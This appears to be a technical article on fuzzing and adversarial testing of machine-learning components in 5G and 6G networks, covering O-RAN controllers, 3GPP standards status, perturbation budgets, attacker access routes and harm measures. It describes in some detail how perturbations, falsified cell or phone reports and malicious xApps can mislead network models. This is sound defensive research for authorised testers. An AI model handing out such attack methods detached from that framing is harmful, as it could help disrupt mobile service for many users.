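# Fuzzing machine-learning components of 5G and 6G networks for adversarial weaknesses

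## Learned components in mobile networks and the idea of fuzzing them

Fuzzing is automated testing that generates many varied inputs, feeds them to a system and records the results, often using those results to choose the next inputs. On mobile networks, security engineers mostly use it to find crashes in the software of phones and base stations. Fifth-generation (5G) networks and the designs for their successor, 6G, contain a growing number of learned components, whose output comes from a trained model instead of a hand-written rule. These models estimate radio channels, choose antenna beams, move phones between cells and flag attacks.

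A learned component can accept a valid input, run without crashing and still return a bad decision. Someone who can influence the input may be able to cause this deliberately. Fuzzing a learned component means automatically searching for such inputs, or for network conditions with the same effect, on equipment that the tester owns or has permission to test.

### The path of one phone's data

When a phone uploads a photograph, its radio wave reaches an antenna, where the radio unit turns the wave into digital samples. The distributed unit recovers bits from the samples and schedules when each phone may send. The central unit manages the connection and its encryption. These three units make up a base station, and an operator's base stations form its radio access network, or RAN. Behind the RAN, the core network authenticates the subscriber, tracks the phone's location and routes the photograph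 to the internet.

Learned models can sit at nearly every point on this path. The earliest is channel estimation, the channel being whatever happens to the wave between phone and antenna. In the simplest description the base station receives

$$y = hx + n,$$

where $x$ is the symbol that the phone sent, $h$ is a complex number for the channel's effect on strength and phase, and $n$ is noise. Some symbols are pilots, which the base station knows beforehand, and dividing $y$ by $x$ at a pilot gives a rough value of $h$. A learned channel estimator is a regression model that takes these rough values and returns a cleaner $h$ for all the frequencies and moments in between. Decoding uses $h$ to recover the bits, and researchers have tried neural networks there too.

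In the other direction, the phone measures the channel and reports channel state information (CSI) to the base station. By the time the base station acts on the report, the phone may have moved and the channel changed. One kind of model predicts the channel forward to cover this delay, and another compresses the report to save airtime. Models are also used for beam selection. A large antenna array concentrates its energy in narrow beams, and trying each one takes time, so a model predicts the strongest beam in the whole set from measurements of a few.

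Other decisions concern many phones at once. Traffic steering assigns each phone to a cell. The conventional rule hands a phone over once a neighbouring cell's signal has been stronger by a set margin for a set time, and a learned policy can also weigh load and throughput. Slicing divides one physical network's capacity among virtual networks with different guarantees. Intrusion detectors classify traffic, and jamming detectors classify radio measurements or network statistics. Research on these detectors often uses data from outside mobile networks. *On Attacking Future 5G Networks with Adversarial Examples* (Zolotukhin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists the data sets that researchers use for mobile-network models. The intrusion sets include Wi-Fi traces and general botnet traffic, and the jamming set comes from wireless sensor networks.

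The core network has its own models. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes the core's Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which collects data from the rest of the network and has one part that trains models and another that runs them. Other core functions use its predictions, for instance to set the service quality of a data session or to prepare for a spike in signalling.

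### O-RAN and its two controllers

Kirana, Keyela and colleagues (2026) recount in *ML-Enabled Open RAN* that in older radio access networks, the radio unit, the processing unit behind it and the link between them were proprietary to one manufacturer, which tied the operator to that vendor. O-RAN, a concept dating from 2018, is an open radio access network architecture in which equipment and applications from different vendors work together over published interfaces. It also gives learned components a designated place to run, the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), which comes in two forms.

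*AI Testing Framework for Next-G O-RAN Networks* (Tang, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes how O-RAN divides control between a near-real-time and a non-real-time RAN intelligent controller (RIC). The near-real-time RIC sits at the edge of the network and works in loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. It hosts xApps, small applications that read key performance measurements (KPMs) such as load and throughput and send control actions back to the base stations over the E2 interface. Typical xApp tasks are scheduling, traffic shaping and handover. The non-real-time RIC works in loops of 1 second or longer. Its rApps set policies for many base stations at once, for example on slicing or frequency management, and it sends these policies to the near-real-time RIC over the A1 interface. Models are trained in the non-real-time RIC and can run in either controller.

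Channel estimation and decoding fit into neither loop. A 5G transmission slot lasts a millisecond at most, so models for these tasks have to run inside the base station or the phone. Tang and colleagues assign some physical-layer tasks, such as recognising the modulation of an interfering signal, to a "real-time" RIC, but they describe that controller as a future one. The loop time largely determines how a tester can feed inputs to a model. An xApp takes in tables of measurements, which a simulator can supply, whereas a channel estimator takes in radio samples.

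### What was standard by late 2026

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks in numbered releases. In Release 18, it studied learned models for the air interface, the radio link between phone and base station. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) reports that the study found performance gains, but also difficulty in making models generalise and in making models from different vendors work together. 3GPP then turned part of the study into binding specification in Release 19. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026), a briefing by the chair of 3GPP's system-architecture group and the former chair of its radio group, lists the features of Release 19 and the work under way in Release 20. The summary below draws on these lists and the account by Taksande and colleagues.

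| Learned function | Where the model runs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam prediction | Phone or base station | Specified in Release 19 |
| CSI prediction | Phone | Specified in Release 19 |
| Positioning | Phone, base station or core | Specified in Release 19 |
| Slicing; coverage and capacity | Radio access network | Data collection and signalling in Release 19 |
| Prediction of service quality and abnormal signalling | Core (NWDAF) | Specified in Release 19 |
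| CSI compression | Half in the phone, half in the base station | Release 20, in progress |
| Prediction of handover measurements | Phone | Release 20, in progress |
| Traffic steering and scheduling | xApp | O-RAN specifies the controller and interfaces; learned policies known mainly from research |
| Channel estimation and decoding | Phone or base station | Outside both releases' feature lists; known mainly from research |
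| Intrusion and jamming detection | xApp, base station or core | Known mainly from research |

The Release 19 specifications define the signalling around a model, which covers how the phone and network agree to use it, monitor it, switch it off and fall back to a conventional method, but they leave the model itself to the vendor. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* that 3GPP supplies no standard data set or recommended baseline model, only parameter settings that companies can use to simulate their own data. Two phones that both comply with Release 19 may therefore contain quite different beam predictors, so a weakness found in one is only limited evidence that the other shares it.

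Gao and colleagues also show that such models can be brittle even without an attacker. They trained CSI-feedback models on channels from one simulator and tested them on channels from another that models propagation differently. Performance collapsed, but further training on data from the second simulator restored most of it.

Some of the related 3GPP standards work was still unfinished in 2026. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) dates the completion of the core Release 19 air-interface work to 2025, with performance evaluation and device conformance continuing through 2026. For Release 20, 3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) show that the responsible working group was still discussing the size and composition of its evaluation data set in May. Jain and Chen give March 2027 as the date for freezing Release 20's detailed protocols.

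None of this establishes what operators run. A finished specification does not show that anyone has switched the feature on, and 3GPP's feature lists do not count live deployments. Networks can also contain models that the specifications do not mention. 3GPP standardises what phones and base stations send each other, so a vendor can put a neural network inside its own channel estimator without new signalling or anyone's agreement. The buyer of a closed base station may not know that the model is there.

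6G is further off, and its first specifications will come in Release 21. 3GPP fixed the timetable for that release in June 2026, according to Chen (2026), *3GPP sets 6G Release 21 timeline*, in the trade paper DIGITIMES. In October it was still undecided where AI would fit in the 6G core. Tomás (2026), in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses*, describes a choice between building it into the network functions, giving it a separate domain and adopting an agent-based design. On the radio side, Jain and Chen complain of "(way too) many use cases" and no clear way to shorten the list. They do record one firm requirement, that a 6G system must also be able to operate without AI. If designers keep to it, networks will still have a conventional method to switch to when a learned component fails, and testers can compare the component with that method.

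### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen so that a model gives a wrong or harmful output, usually by making a small change to a normal input. For a classifier $f$ that labels the input $x$ correctly, the changed input $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in \mathcal{X}.$$

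$\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. In radio work, testers often state it relative to signal strength. The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the feasible inputs, those that the assumed attacker or the physical world could produce. Many learned components in a network return a number instead of a label. The inequality is of little use for them because almost any change to the input shifts the output slightly. Testers usually look instead for the $\delta$ within the budget that makes the error $\|f(x+\delta)-y\|$ largest, where $y$ is the correct value. Zolotukhin and colleagues note that regression has no natural margin at which an attack has succeeded, so the tester has to set one.

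Tiny changes to a model's inputs can have a large effect when their signs are chosen so that the effects add up. Suppose a jamming detector multiplies each of 1,000 measurements by a weight of either $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the sum is above zero. If every measurement changes by 0.01 with a random sign, the effects mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about $0.01 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.16$. If each change instead has the opposite sign to its weight, the sum falls by $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 1000 = 5$, about thirty times as much. Real models are not linear, but the example shows why a model can tolerate a good deal of ordinary noise and still fail under a chosen perturbation, and why a fuzzer that mutates inputs blindly can miss the failure.

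A tester with white-box access can find the right signs easily, because they have the model's parameters and can compute directly which change to the input raises the error fastest. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may be a score for each class or only the final label. Zolotukhin and colleagues consider black-box attacks the more realistic threat to 5G, because an attacker would have to break into the network component that holds a model before reading it. Unlike an attacker, a vendor testing its own xApp already has white-box access, though an operator who buys that xApp may have only black-box access.

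### The parts of a fuzzer

Most fuzzers have the same few parts, and a fuzzer for ordinary protocol software illustrates them well. *CovFUZZ* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2024) presents one for the attach procedure, the messages a 4G or 5G device exchanges with a network to join it.

Fuzzing starts from seed inputs, which are valid examples that the fuzzer then alters, or mutates. CovFUZZ gets its seeds from open-source network software, which produces correct packets as it would for any phone. Every field in every packet has a probability of mutation, and the fuzzer changes fields according to these probabilities or replaces the whole packet with another.

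The test harness delivers the altered input and then returns the system to a known state. In CovFUZZ, the harness includes hooks that intercept each packet in the network software, pass it to the fuzzer and pause the exchange until the altered version comes back. The hooks sit above and below the encryption layer, so the fuzzer can change protected fields before the software encrypts them. Between attempts, the harness switches the phone's airplane mode on and off to make the phone reattach to the network.

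An oracle is the rule that decides whether an outcome counts as a failure. CovFUZZ's oracle checks whether the program is still running or the phone still responds. An added memory checker detects illegal memory accesses in the open-source targets.

CovFUZZ measures which parts of the target's code each input runs and uses this feedback to adjust its mutation probabilities so that later inputs reach more of the code. On an open-source 4G target, this increased code coverage over a well-tuned random fuzzer by 47.6% for messages sent to the phone and 11.9% for messages sent by it. Commercial phones do not expose their code coverage, so Siroš and colleagues also tried estimating it from the open-source software at the other end of the link, which gave gains of 23.9% and 11.3%, respectively. Tests on twelve commercial devices found vulnerabilities in ten of them.

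Garbelini, Shang and colleagues, in *5GHOUL*, use a different kind of feedback. Their fuzzer, 5Ghoul, builds a map of protocol states from recordings of normal connections, then uses an evolutionary search to favour mutations that exercise more transitions between states. It works over the air on closed commercial devices, where holding a packet for more than about a millisecond can break the connection. After a crash, it also looks for the smallest set of altered packets that reproduces the fault. In one case, two of the three malformed packets were enough. Tested on seven commercial devices and one open-source implementation, 5Ghoul found 14 vulnerabilities, 12 of them new. Ten of the new ones affect Qualcomm and MediaTek modems found in more than 710 smartphone models.

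### Three activities under one name

CovFUZZ and 5Ghoul are protocol fuzzers, which send malformed or out-of-order messages to find crashes and hangs in network software. This is what fuzzing usually means in mobile security. Siroš and colleagues state that CovFUZZ does not look for logical bugs, where the software keeps running but does the wrong thing. That limit comes largely from the choice of oracle, the check that decides whether a test has exposed a bug. Garbelini and colleagues, for example, report that they could extend 5Ghoul to detect downgrade attacks, which involve no crash.

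The survey by Zolotukhin and colleagues uses the word "fuzzing" differently. Its section on "fuzzing frameworks" covers attack libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox, which bundle many algorithms for generating adversarial examples. To run one, the user supplies a model, a labelled input, a criterion for what counts as adversarial and a measure of how large the change is, and picks an algorithm. Most parts of a fuzzer have an equivalent here. The labelled input is the seed, the criterion is the oracle, and the algorithm mutates the input using the model's gradients or outputs as feedback. CovFUZZ has no equivalent of the size measure and can change a packet by any amount. An attack library needs very little harness because it calls the model directly in software. The user has to work out whether a radio signal could produce the resulting input, because the library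 does not check this.

Network-state fuzzing searches over user positions, loads, outages and interference rather than small changes to one input. Hashemi Natanzi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Fuzzing for Vulnerability Assessment of 5G Traffic Steering Algorithms*, apply it to traffic steering, using a genetic algorithm to evolve simulated networks in which users get poor service. They say this fills a gap because protocol fuzzing focuses on implementation errors and doesn't examine the steering logic. The method needs no attacker, since a badly placed crowd and a failed cell may be enough to cause poor service. It works on hand-written rules as well as learned policies.

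A base station might have 64 beams and a model that measures 8 of them to predict the best of all 64. Suppose the best beam for a certain phone is beam 12, with a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, but a slight disturbance of the measurements makes the model choose beam 41, whose signal is only as strong as the noise. By Shannon's formula, $\log_2(1+\text{SNR})$, where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, the link's maximum data rate falls from 6.7 to 1.0 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth, a loss of 85%.

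A protocol fuzzer such as CovFUZZ would be unlikely to produce the disturbance, because it alters packet fields and does not touch the physical layer, where the phone measures its beams. Even if a tester supplied the disturbed measurements by hand, the oracle would report no failure, because 41 is a legal beam number, the program is still running and no memory error has occurred. Code coverage would not guide the search either, since a neural network performs practically the same multiplications and additions whichever beam it chooses. To find this fault, a tester has to vary the measurements and compare the chosen beam with the one that a full sweep of all 64 would have picked.

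## Deciding what an attacker could change

A tester has to choose an attacker before starting the search, because that choice determines the set $\mathcal{X}$ of feasible inputs. In the example above, the phone's owner might make it report any eight numbers as its beam measurements. A stranger with a transmitter can only add energy to what the phone's antenna picks up, and cannot see the model's input or the beam it chooses. A model may therefore withstand the stranger but fail against the owner. If the search is not restricted to feasible inputs, it will usually find some input that breaks the model, whether or not the attacker could produce it.

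### Access routes

| Route | What can change | Sees the model's input? | Sees its output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signal added over the air | Radio samples and whatever the receiver computes from them, such as beam strengths or noise power | No | Rarely |
| One or more phones | The phones' own reports (signal strength, channel quality, position) and their own traffic | Only their own part | Only through the service they get |
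| Dishonest cell | Measurements that the cell reports about itself and its phones | Only its own part | Indirectly, as phones arrive and leave |
| Malicious or over-privileged application | Any shared measurement that it has permission to write | Often | Often |

An outsider with a transmitter has the least information. Zolotukhin, Miraghaie and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Assessing Vulnerabilities of the 5G Networks to Adversarial Examples* that the attacker's receiver picks up the signal through a different channel with different interference, and that the model's output normally stays inside the network. Some components still reveal their decisions. An attacker whose traffic stops getting through can infer that an intrusion detector flagged it. An attacker who sends fake requests to a slicing controller learns which ones succeeded, and anyone with a radio can detect whether a base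 station has started transmitting on a shared frequency.

The network accepts measurements from phones, so a modified phone can report false ones. It can also change its real behaviour, such as by sending more packets. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to learned systems, gives the example of a botnet whose phones feed manipulated traffic patterns and service-quality data to a traffic-steering application. An attacker with one phone can change only that phone's entries, and a controller that combines data from many phones may barely react, so the description of the attacker should state how many phones they control.

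A cell reports on itself and on every phone it serves, so an attacker who controls one can falsify all of those reports. An attacker who can alter messages on the E2 interface, which connects the base station to the controller, can do the same without controlling a cell. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, calls this KPM poisoning. The name is a little confusing because poisoning in machine learning usually means corrupting a model's training data, while here the false measurements reach a model that is already running.

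Applications on the near-real-time RIC, called xApps, exchange measurements through a common database, the shared data layer. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) describes how a malicious xApp might get in through a compromised supplier or a forged certificate. The xApp could then read the measurements and derived features that other xApps use and, where access rules are lax, their models' outputs. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) assumes that such an xApp can also write to the database, citing a study by O-RAN's security working group that noted a lack of robust authentication and authorisation for these databases. An operator can check this assumption on its own platform by listing which applications have write permission.

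### A signal added over the air

With an attacker transmitting, the received signal $y = hx + n$ becomes

$$y = hx + g\delta + n,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation that the attacker sends and $g$ is the channel from the attacker to the receiver. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks*, use this model, with matrices for the channels, to attack a classifier that recognises a signal's modulation. The receiver gets $g\delta$ and not $\delta$, so an attacker who wants a particular disturbance at the model's input has to know $g$ and correct for it before transmitting. The paper's white-box attacker does know $g$, along with the classifier and the receiver's input.

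Testers commonly state the perturbation budget at the receiver, as the size of $g\delta$ relative to $hx$. Zolotukhin and colleagues use budgets of 1%, 10% and 100% of signal strength, which they define as the average Euclidean norm of the samples in the data set. This is a ratio of amplitudes, and an amplitude ratio $a$ equals $20\log_{10}a$ decibels:

$$0.01 \to -40\ \text{dB}, \qquad 0.1 \to -20\ \text{dB}, \qquad 1 \to 0\ \text{dB}.$$

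Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the 10% amplitude budget is 1% of the signal's power, or −20 dB. A budget of 10% of the power would be −10 dB, or 32% of the amplitude, so a bare percentage in a test report is ambiguous. On a link where the signal is 10 dB above the noise, a −20 dB perturbation is 10 dB weaker than the noise. A 0 dB perturbation is as strong as the signal, and the attack is close to plain jamming.

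Because the 10% budget is relative to the average norm, a sample with half that norm can be perturbed by 20% of its own norm, or −14 dB. The conversion to decibels also makes sense only when the model's input consists of radio amplitudes. If the input combines power readings with a signal-to-noise ratio, 10% of its norm doesn't correspond to any power an attacker could transmit.

To find the transmit power the attacker would need, the tester adds the difference in path loss to the budget. If the attacker's path to the base station loses 15 dB more than the phone's, a −20 dB budget means transmitting at −5 dB relative to the phone, or about a third of its power. The transmitter also limits the shape of the perturbation. *AIR* (2023), an attack on a neural network that recovers bits from a received signal, caps the peak-to-average power ratio as well as the power. A perturbation with all its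 energy in one sample out of 100 has a peak 20 dB above its average, which many amplifiers would distort. *AIR* assumes an ideal, constant channel, so the same cap holds at the transmitter and the receiver. Echoes in a real channel change the peaks, so the tester should apply the cap to $\delta$ itself when modeling one.

Even with the right power, the attacker rarely knows the phase at which the perturbation will arrive. Let $c$ be the gradient of the model's error, the direction in which the error rises fastest. A small perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ along $c$ raises the error by about $\varepsilon\|c\|$. If it arrives rotated by an unknown phase $\theta$, only the part that still points along $c$ counts to first order:

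$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\|c\|\cos\theta, \qquad \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\cos\theta\,d\theta = 0.$$

A phase rotation of 60° halves the perturbation's effect, and one of 90° removes it. At 180°, the perturbation slightly improves the model's answer. Averaged over random phases, the gains and losses cancel.

The attack can still do harm. A third of all phases lie within 60° of the right one, where at least half the effect remains, and the attacker may need only a few failures. Larger perturbations also have second-order effects, which generally do not average to zero. The attacker can also prepare for the rotation. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) trains a generator of perturbations while rotating each one by a random $\theta$, which favours perturbations that work at many phases. A tester can likewise draw a new phase for every trial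 and report the share of trials that fail.

The attacker's timing also matters. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) reports a real-time attack on a model that identifies LoRa devices by small quirks of their transmitters. LoRa is a low-power radio technology for sensors. The attacker's radio took its timing from the first two preambles, the publicly known patterns that open each packet, then sent a universal perturbation prepared beforehand. Although the perturbation missed the start of every packet, it worked better than the same perturbation sent continuously without alignment. LoRa packets last much longer than a 5G slot, so an attacker on 5G has less time to react, but 5G base stations broadcast regular timing signals that the attacker could use.

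Many published attacks are tested under assumptions that remove these difficulties. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) assumes that the perturbation arrives synchronised with the wanted signal. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) adds the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas with perfect timing, and states that its results show a vulnerability of the receiver model, not an attack that someone could carry out over the air. It also includes a more practical case, in which the attacker designs the perturbation on one set of channels and uses it on others. Tests with a perfectly informed attacker are still useful to a vendor because they show how badly a model can fail, but they are poor evidence of how likely that failure is.

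### Which false measurements are feasible

A controller that reads tables of measurements instead of radio samples also has rules for its inputs, including limits on range and rounding. A phone reports channel quality as a whole number from 0 to 15, and signal strength in whole decibels. Suppose a search finds that lowering a reading of −91 dBm by 0.3 dB changes the controller's decision. The phone would still report −91, so no phone can cause this failure. The test harness should clip and round each candidate before the model receives it. If it does so only at the end, the search may use its whole run testing differences that rounding erases.

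Other rules require features to agree with one another. For a jamming detector trained on measurements from real equipment, Zolotukhin and colleagues kept only the features that someone could affect over the air: average received power, average signal power, average noise power and signal-to-noise ratio. Without added constraints, an attack library treats these as four independent numbers. Starting from a signal of −80 dBm, noise of −95 dBm and a ratio of 15 dB, it might raise the signal to −79 dBm and lower the ratio to 12 dB while leaving the noise unchanged, although the ratio would then have to be 16 dB. If the received power is the sum of signal and noise, it must also be about −78.9 dBm. Only two of the four features are then independent, so the simplest remedy is to let the fuzzer vary those two and calculate the rest.

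Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, give three general rules for turning recorded data into a realistic attack:

- Change only what the assumed attacker could influence.
- Update every value that depends on the change.
- Respect the limits of the process that produced the data, such as the maximum payload of a packet.

Applying a change to the raw data and then running the usual preprocessing carries the change's side effects through to the model's features. Altering a phone's reference signal received power also requires altering its reference signal received quality, which is linked to it. Similarly, adding packets changes the average time between them.

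Which changes are feasible also depends on the attacker's route. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, the malicious xApp replaces Latin letters in stored message names such as *RRCSetupRequest* with Cyrillic or Armenian letters that look alike, to disrupt a model that takes the names as input. An application with write access to the database can do this easily, but a phone cannot, because these messages travel over the air in a binary encoding that does not contain their names.

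### Attacks with nothing but phones

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that both white-box and black-box attacks on a 5G component normally require a break-in, since even the model's outputs may be visible only from inside. Their "myopic" attacker fully controls some ordinary phones but has no access to the network's equipment. This attacker knows some of the model's features and can influence even fewer. They have to guess which changes will work, because they see neither the prediction nor the training data, and the network's response to their phones depends on so many other users that they can learn little from it. They also have no reason to look for the smallest change that works if they are able to make a larger one.

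To test the idea, the team rebuilt six published prototypes from public data sets.

| Prototype | What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing, from traffic records | Up to 300 random bytes added to each packet from six devices | Strong effect on three devices, slight on the other three |
| Channel-quality prediction, from current measurements | Signal strength, packet count, byte count | Large loss of accuracy from signal strength; none from packets or bytes alone |
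| Channel-quality prediction, from past reports | One false report a minute for ten minutes | Errors built up, and were worst when the false value was 0 |
| Modulation recognition | 25 to 100 of 256 radio measurements | Large changes defeated both models tested |
| Power allocation among 20 phones | The reported position of one phone | That phone gained about 3% in spectral efficiency; others in its cell lost 3–20% |
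| Slicing, from service requirements | Day and hour | No attack succeeded |

They count five of the six as broken. The most striking case is the prediction from past reports, where ten false values among roughly 600 were enough to break it. The model predicts from the last 30 reports and keeps updating itself on new ones, so each false report affects many later predictions.

Some of the other cases are further from a real mobile network. The traffic records come from a university campus in 2011. In the modulation test, the worst case alters exactly the 25 measurements that matter most to the classifier, which an attacker transmitting blindly could not target. The power-allocation model's output was correct for the positions it received, but one of those positions was false, so whether this counts as a failure of the model depends on the oracle.

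The slicing classifier that withstood the attack relied on features such as the permitted packet delay, which only the operator can set. Apruzzese and colleagues call it secure by design, though only against this kind of attacker. Someone able to change the base station's configuration could also alter those features. This suggests starting any test by listing the model's features and who could change each one, which takes little effort and is sometimes enough to rule out an attacker.

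Several operators told Apruzzese and colleagues in interviews that such attacks were feasible. However, the researchers did not run any of their experiments on an operator's model, and they do not claim that every deployed model is vulnerable.

### False reports from cells

A cell's operator may have a financial reason to lie. In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) consider networks shared by several operators, where an operator earns money for the phones its cells serve. They connected a simulator of six cells and 50 randomly moving phones to an open-source version of the near-real-time RIC. One xApp stored the measurements, which they call key performance indicators (KPIs), and another flagged phones with unusual service. For each flagged phone, a predictor forecast the quality of experience in the neighbouring cells, and the traffic-steering xApp used these forecasts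 to decide whether to move the phone.

The attacker falsified its own cell's KPIs to make the cell's forecast look better. It needed to know which steering method the network used, but it did not need to break into the controller. It trained a surrogate model to imitate the predictor and used HopSkipJump, an algorithm from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, to find KPIs that would move the forecast into a higher category, for example from "average" to "good".

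This cell served an average of 4.27 phones with honest reports and 10.61 with false ones. That is an increase of 148.5%, not the "248.5% greater" given in the abstract, which is the ratio of the two averages. Most of the extra phones came from one other cell, whose average fell from 14.34 to 8.21. When two cells sent false reports at once, their averages rose from 8.97 to 13.83 and from 4.56 to 11.21, and that other cell lost half its phones.

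Each attack started from the same conditions as its honest baseline, which makes the comparison fair, but the paper reports only two such pairs. One honest cell averaged 14.01 phones in the first baseline and 6.82 in the second, a larger gap than the 6.34 phones the dishonest cell gained. Runs from many more starting positions would show whether a factor of 2.5 is typical. The results also count only phones, not how much worse service became for those that moved.

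Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, assume an attacker who has compromised a base station's central or distributed unit, or who alters its reports on the E2 interface. They ran a commercial O-RAN emulator for three hours with 50 phones and three base stations. Every second, they recorded each phone's throughput, packets per second and resource blocks used (units of time and frequency), for both uplink and downlink. They then chose phones and periods at random, fitted a normal distribution to each phone's measurements, multiplied its means and covariances by 1.2 to 1.5, and replaced the true values with samples from the amplified distribution. Their detector's success rate ranged from 62% to 99%, and was higher with larger amplification and longer sequences of reports.

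These values obey some feasibility rules but may break others. Multiplying all the covariances by the same factor preserves the correlations, so throughput still tends to rise with the number of resource blocks. But a normal distribution produces fractions and sometimes negative numbers, and values drawn independently each second would lack the continuity of real traffic. Unless the harness corrects for this, a detector may score well partly by recognising data that no competent attacker would send.

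The experiment also doesn't show how much damage the false KPIs would do, because no controller acted on them. Alimohammadi and colleagues instead use reasoning to rate the severity for six uses of KPIs. They rate it high for traffic steering, where false values could trigger needless handovers, and for energy saving, where the controller could switch off cells that people are using. They rate it moderate for three other uses and low for one. The ratings are plausible, but Aizikovich and colleagues give stronger evidence of harm, because their false reports went through a working control loop and moved phones to different cells.

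### Which threats to test first

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* (Sanon, Sant and Schotten, 2025) argues that many attacks that work in theory pose little practical risk to mobile networks, and that defending against all of them would waste money. It uses a measure from earlier work that defines risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. By the paper's figures, robust models cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones, and they are often less accurate on normal inputs.

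In one example from Sanon and colleagues, a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, and 1% of its inputs are adversarial. If the model fails on every adversarial input, its overall accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.99$, or 94.05%, so a robust replacement is worth having only if it is at least that accurate. This treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an adversarial input does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and the robust model is equally accurate on both kinds of input, the minimum worthwhile accuracy falls to about 79%. Sanon and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial errors can be far more damaging in some applications, and give loan fraud as an example.

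They then sort attack algorithms into four groups.

| Group | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Reasonable chance of success and measurable harm | Fast gradient sign method, universal perturbations |
| Solvable | Practical, but existing measures can stop it | ZOO, which needs many queries to the model |
| Unrealistic | Unlikely unless the operator is negligent | DeepFool |
| Impractical | Needs too much information or computing | L-BFGS |

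The sorting is based on judgement rather than experiments, and it is inconsistent about access to the model. L-BFGS is classed as impractical and DeepFool as unrealistic, both partly because they need full access. The fast gradient sign method needs the same access but is classed as realistic because it is quick to compute. An attacker on a live network would probably find it much harder to get hold of the model than to find the computing time. The classification of universal perturbations is easier to defend, because Zolotukhin and colleagues also conclude that a perturbation prepared without seeing the input gives an outsider the best chance of success.

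Probability times cost is more useful for ranking access routes than for ranking algorithms, and the ranking will differ between networks. Sending false reports requires only modified phones, so this route belongs near the top wherever a controller relies on what phones report. A malicious xApp is a serious risk for an operator that installs applications from many vendors, and less so for one that writes its own. A dishonest cell matters most in shared networks, although Aizikovich and colleagues note that a compromised supplier could also put one into a single operator's network.

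## Defining what counts as a failure

After deciding what the attacker can change, the tester needs an oracle, a rule for identifying failures. The simplest oracle for a classifier counts wrong labels. That count alone is a poor measure in a mobile network, because the effect of a wrong label can range from almost nothing to slower service for every user in a sector.

### Wrong labels and real harm

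In *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose among 64 beams using camera, laser-scanner and GPS data recorded on real streets. Their best model picked the strongest beam only half the time, but its choices averaged 98% of the strongest beam's power, because several beams often give similar link quality. For a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, losing 2% of the power lowers the maximum data rate by about 0.4%.

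The average can hide serious failures. It would be 98% if every choice lost 2% of the power, but also if one choice in 50 lost all of it and the others lost none.

The same loss also affects some users more than others. According to *5G-Advanced AI/ML Beam Management* (Jayaweera, Bonfante and colleagues, 2024), 3GPP's study of beam prediction counted a prediction as reliable if the chosen beam was within 1 dB of the best. A loss of 1 dB is about 21% of the power. It lowers the maximum data rate by 5% for a phone whose signal is 100 times the noise, but by 16% for a phone whose signal only equals the noise. Similarly, in the paper's simulations, a model that used wide-beam measurements found a nearly optimal narrow beam less often than one that used narrow-beam measurements. Users at the cell edge got 8.2% less throughput with the wide-beam model, while everyone else got about the same.

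A wrong cell shutdown can do far more damage. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* tests a power-saving rApp that switches capacity cells off when traffic is light. Each sector of the emulated network has one coverage cell and two capacity cells. The attack made the rApp switch off two of the six capacity cells during peak hours. Their users crowded onto the coverage cells, and throughput dropped suddenly. Without the coverage cells, those users would have lost service.

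Each type of component therefore needs a measure of how its errors affect the network. The measures below follow Zolotukhin and colleagues for radio tasks and Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues for traffic steering.

| Component | Harm measure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Channel estimation, beam selection | Achieved sum-rate | Data rate the link could carry after the model's decision, as a share of the rate after a perfect one |
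| Decoding | Bit error rate | Share of bits recovered wrongly |
| Traffic steering | 5th-percentile throughput | Throughput that 95% of users exceed |
| | Handover rate | Moves between cells per user per minute |
| | Fairness | How evenly users share the throughput |
| Slicing | Missed guarantees | Share of time that a slice gets less than its guarantee |
| Energy saving | Lost service | Throughput lost, and users cut off, while cells are off |
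| Intrusion and jamming detection | Missed attacks, false alarms | Share of attacks that raise no alarm, and of normal traffic that raises one |

Detectors need two numbers because overall accuracy can mislead. If 10 of 1,000 traffic flows are attacks, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate but misses every attack. The harm may also appear elsewhere in the network. In another experiment in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, an xApp failed to detect interference, so the base station kept a fixed modulation instead of adapting it. More data blocks then arrived with errors, and throughput fell.

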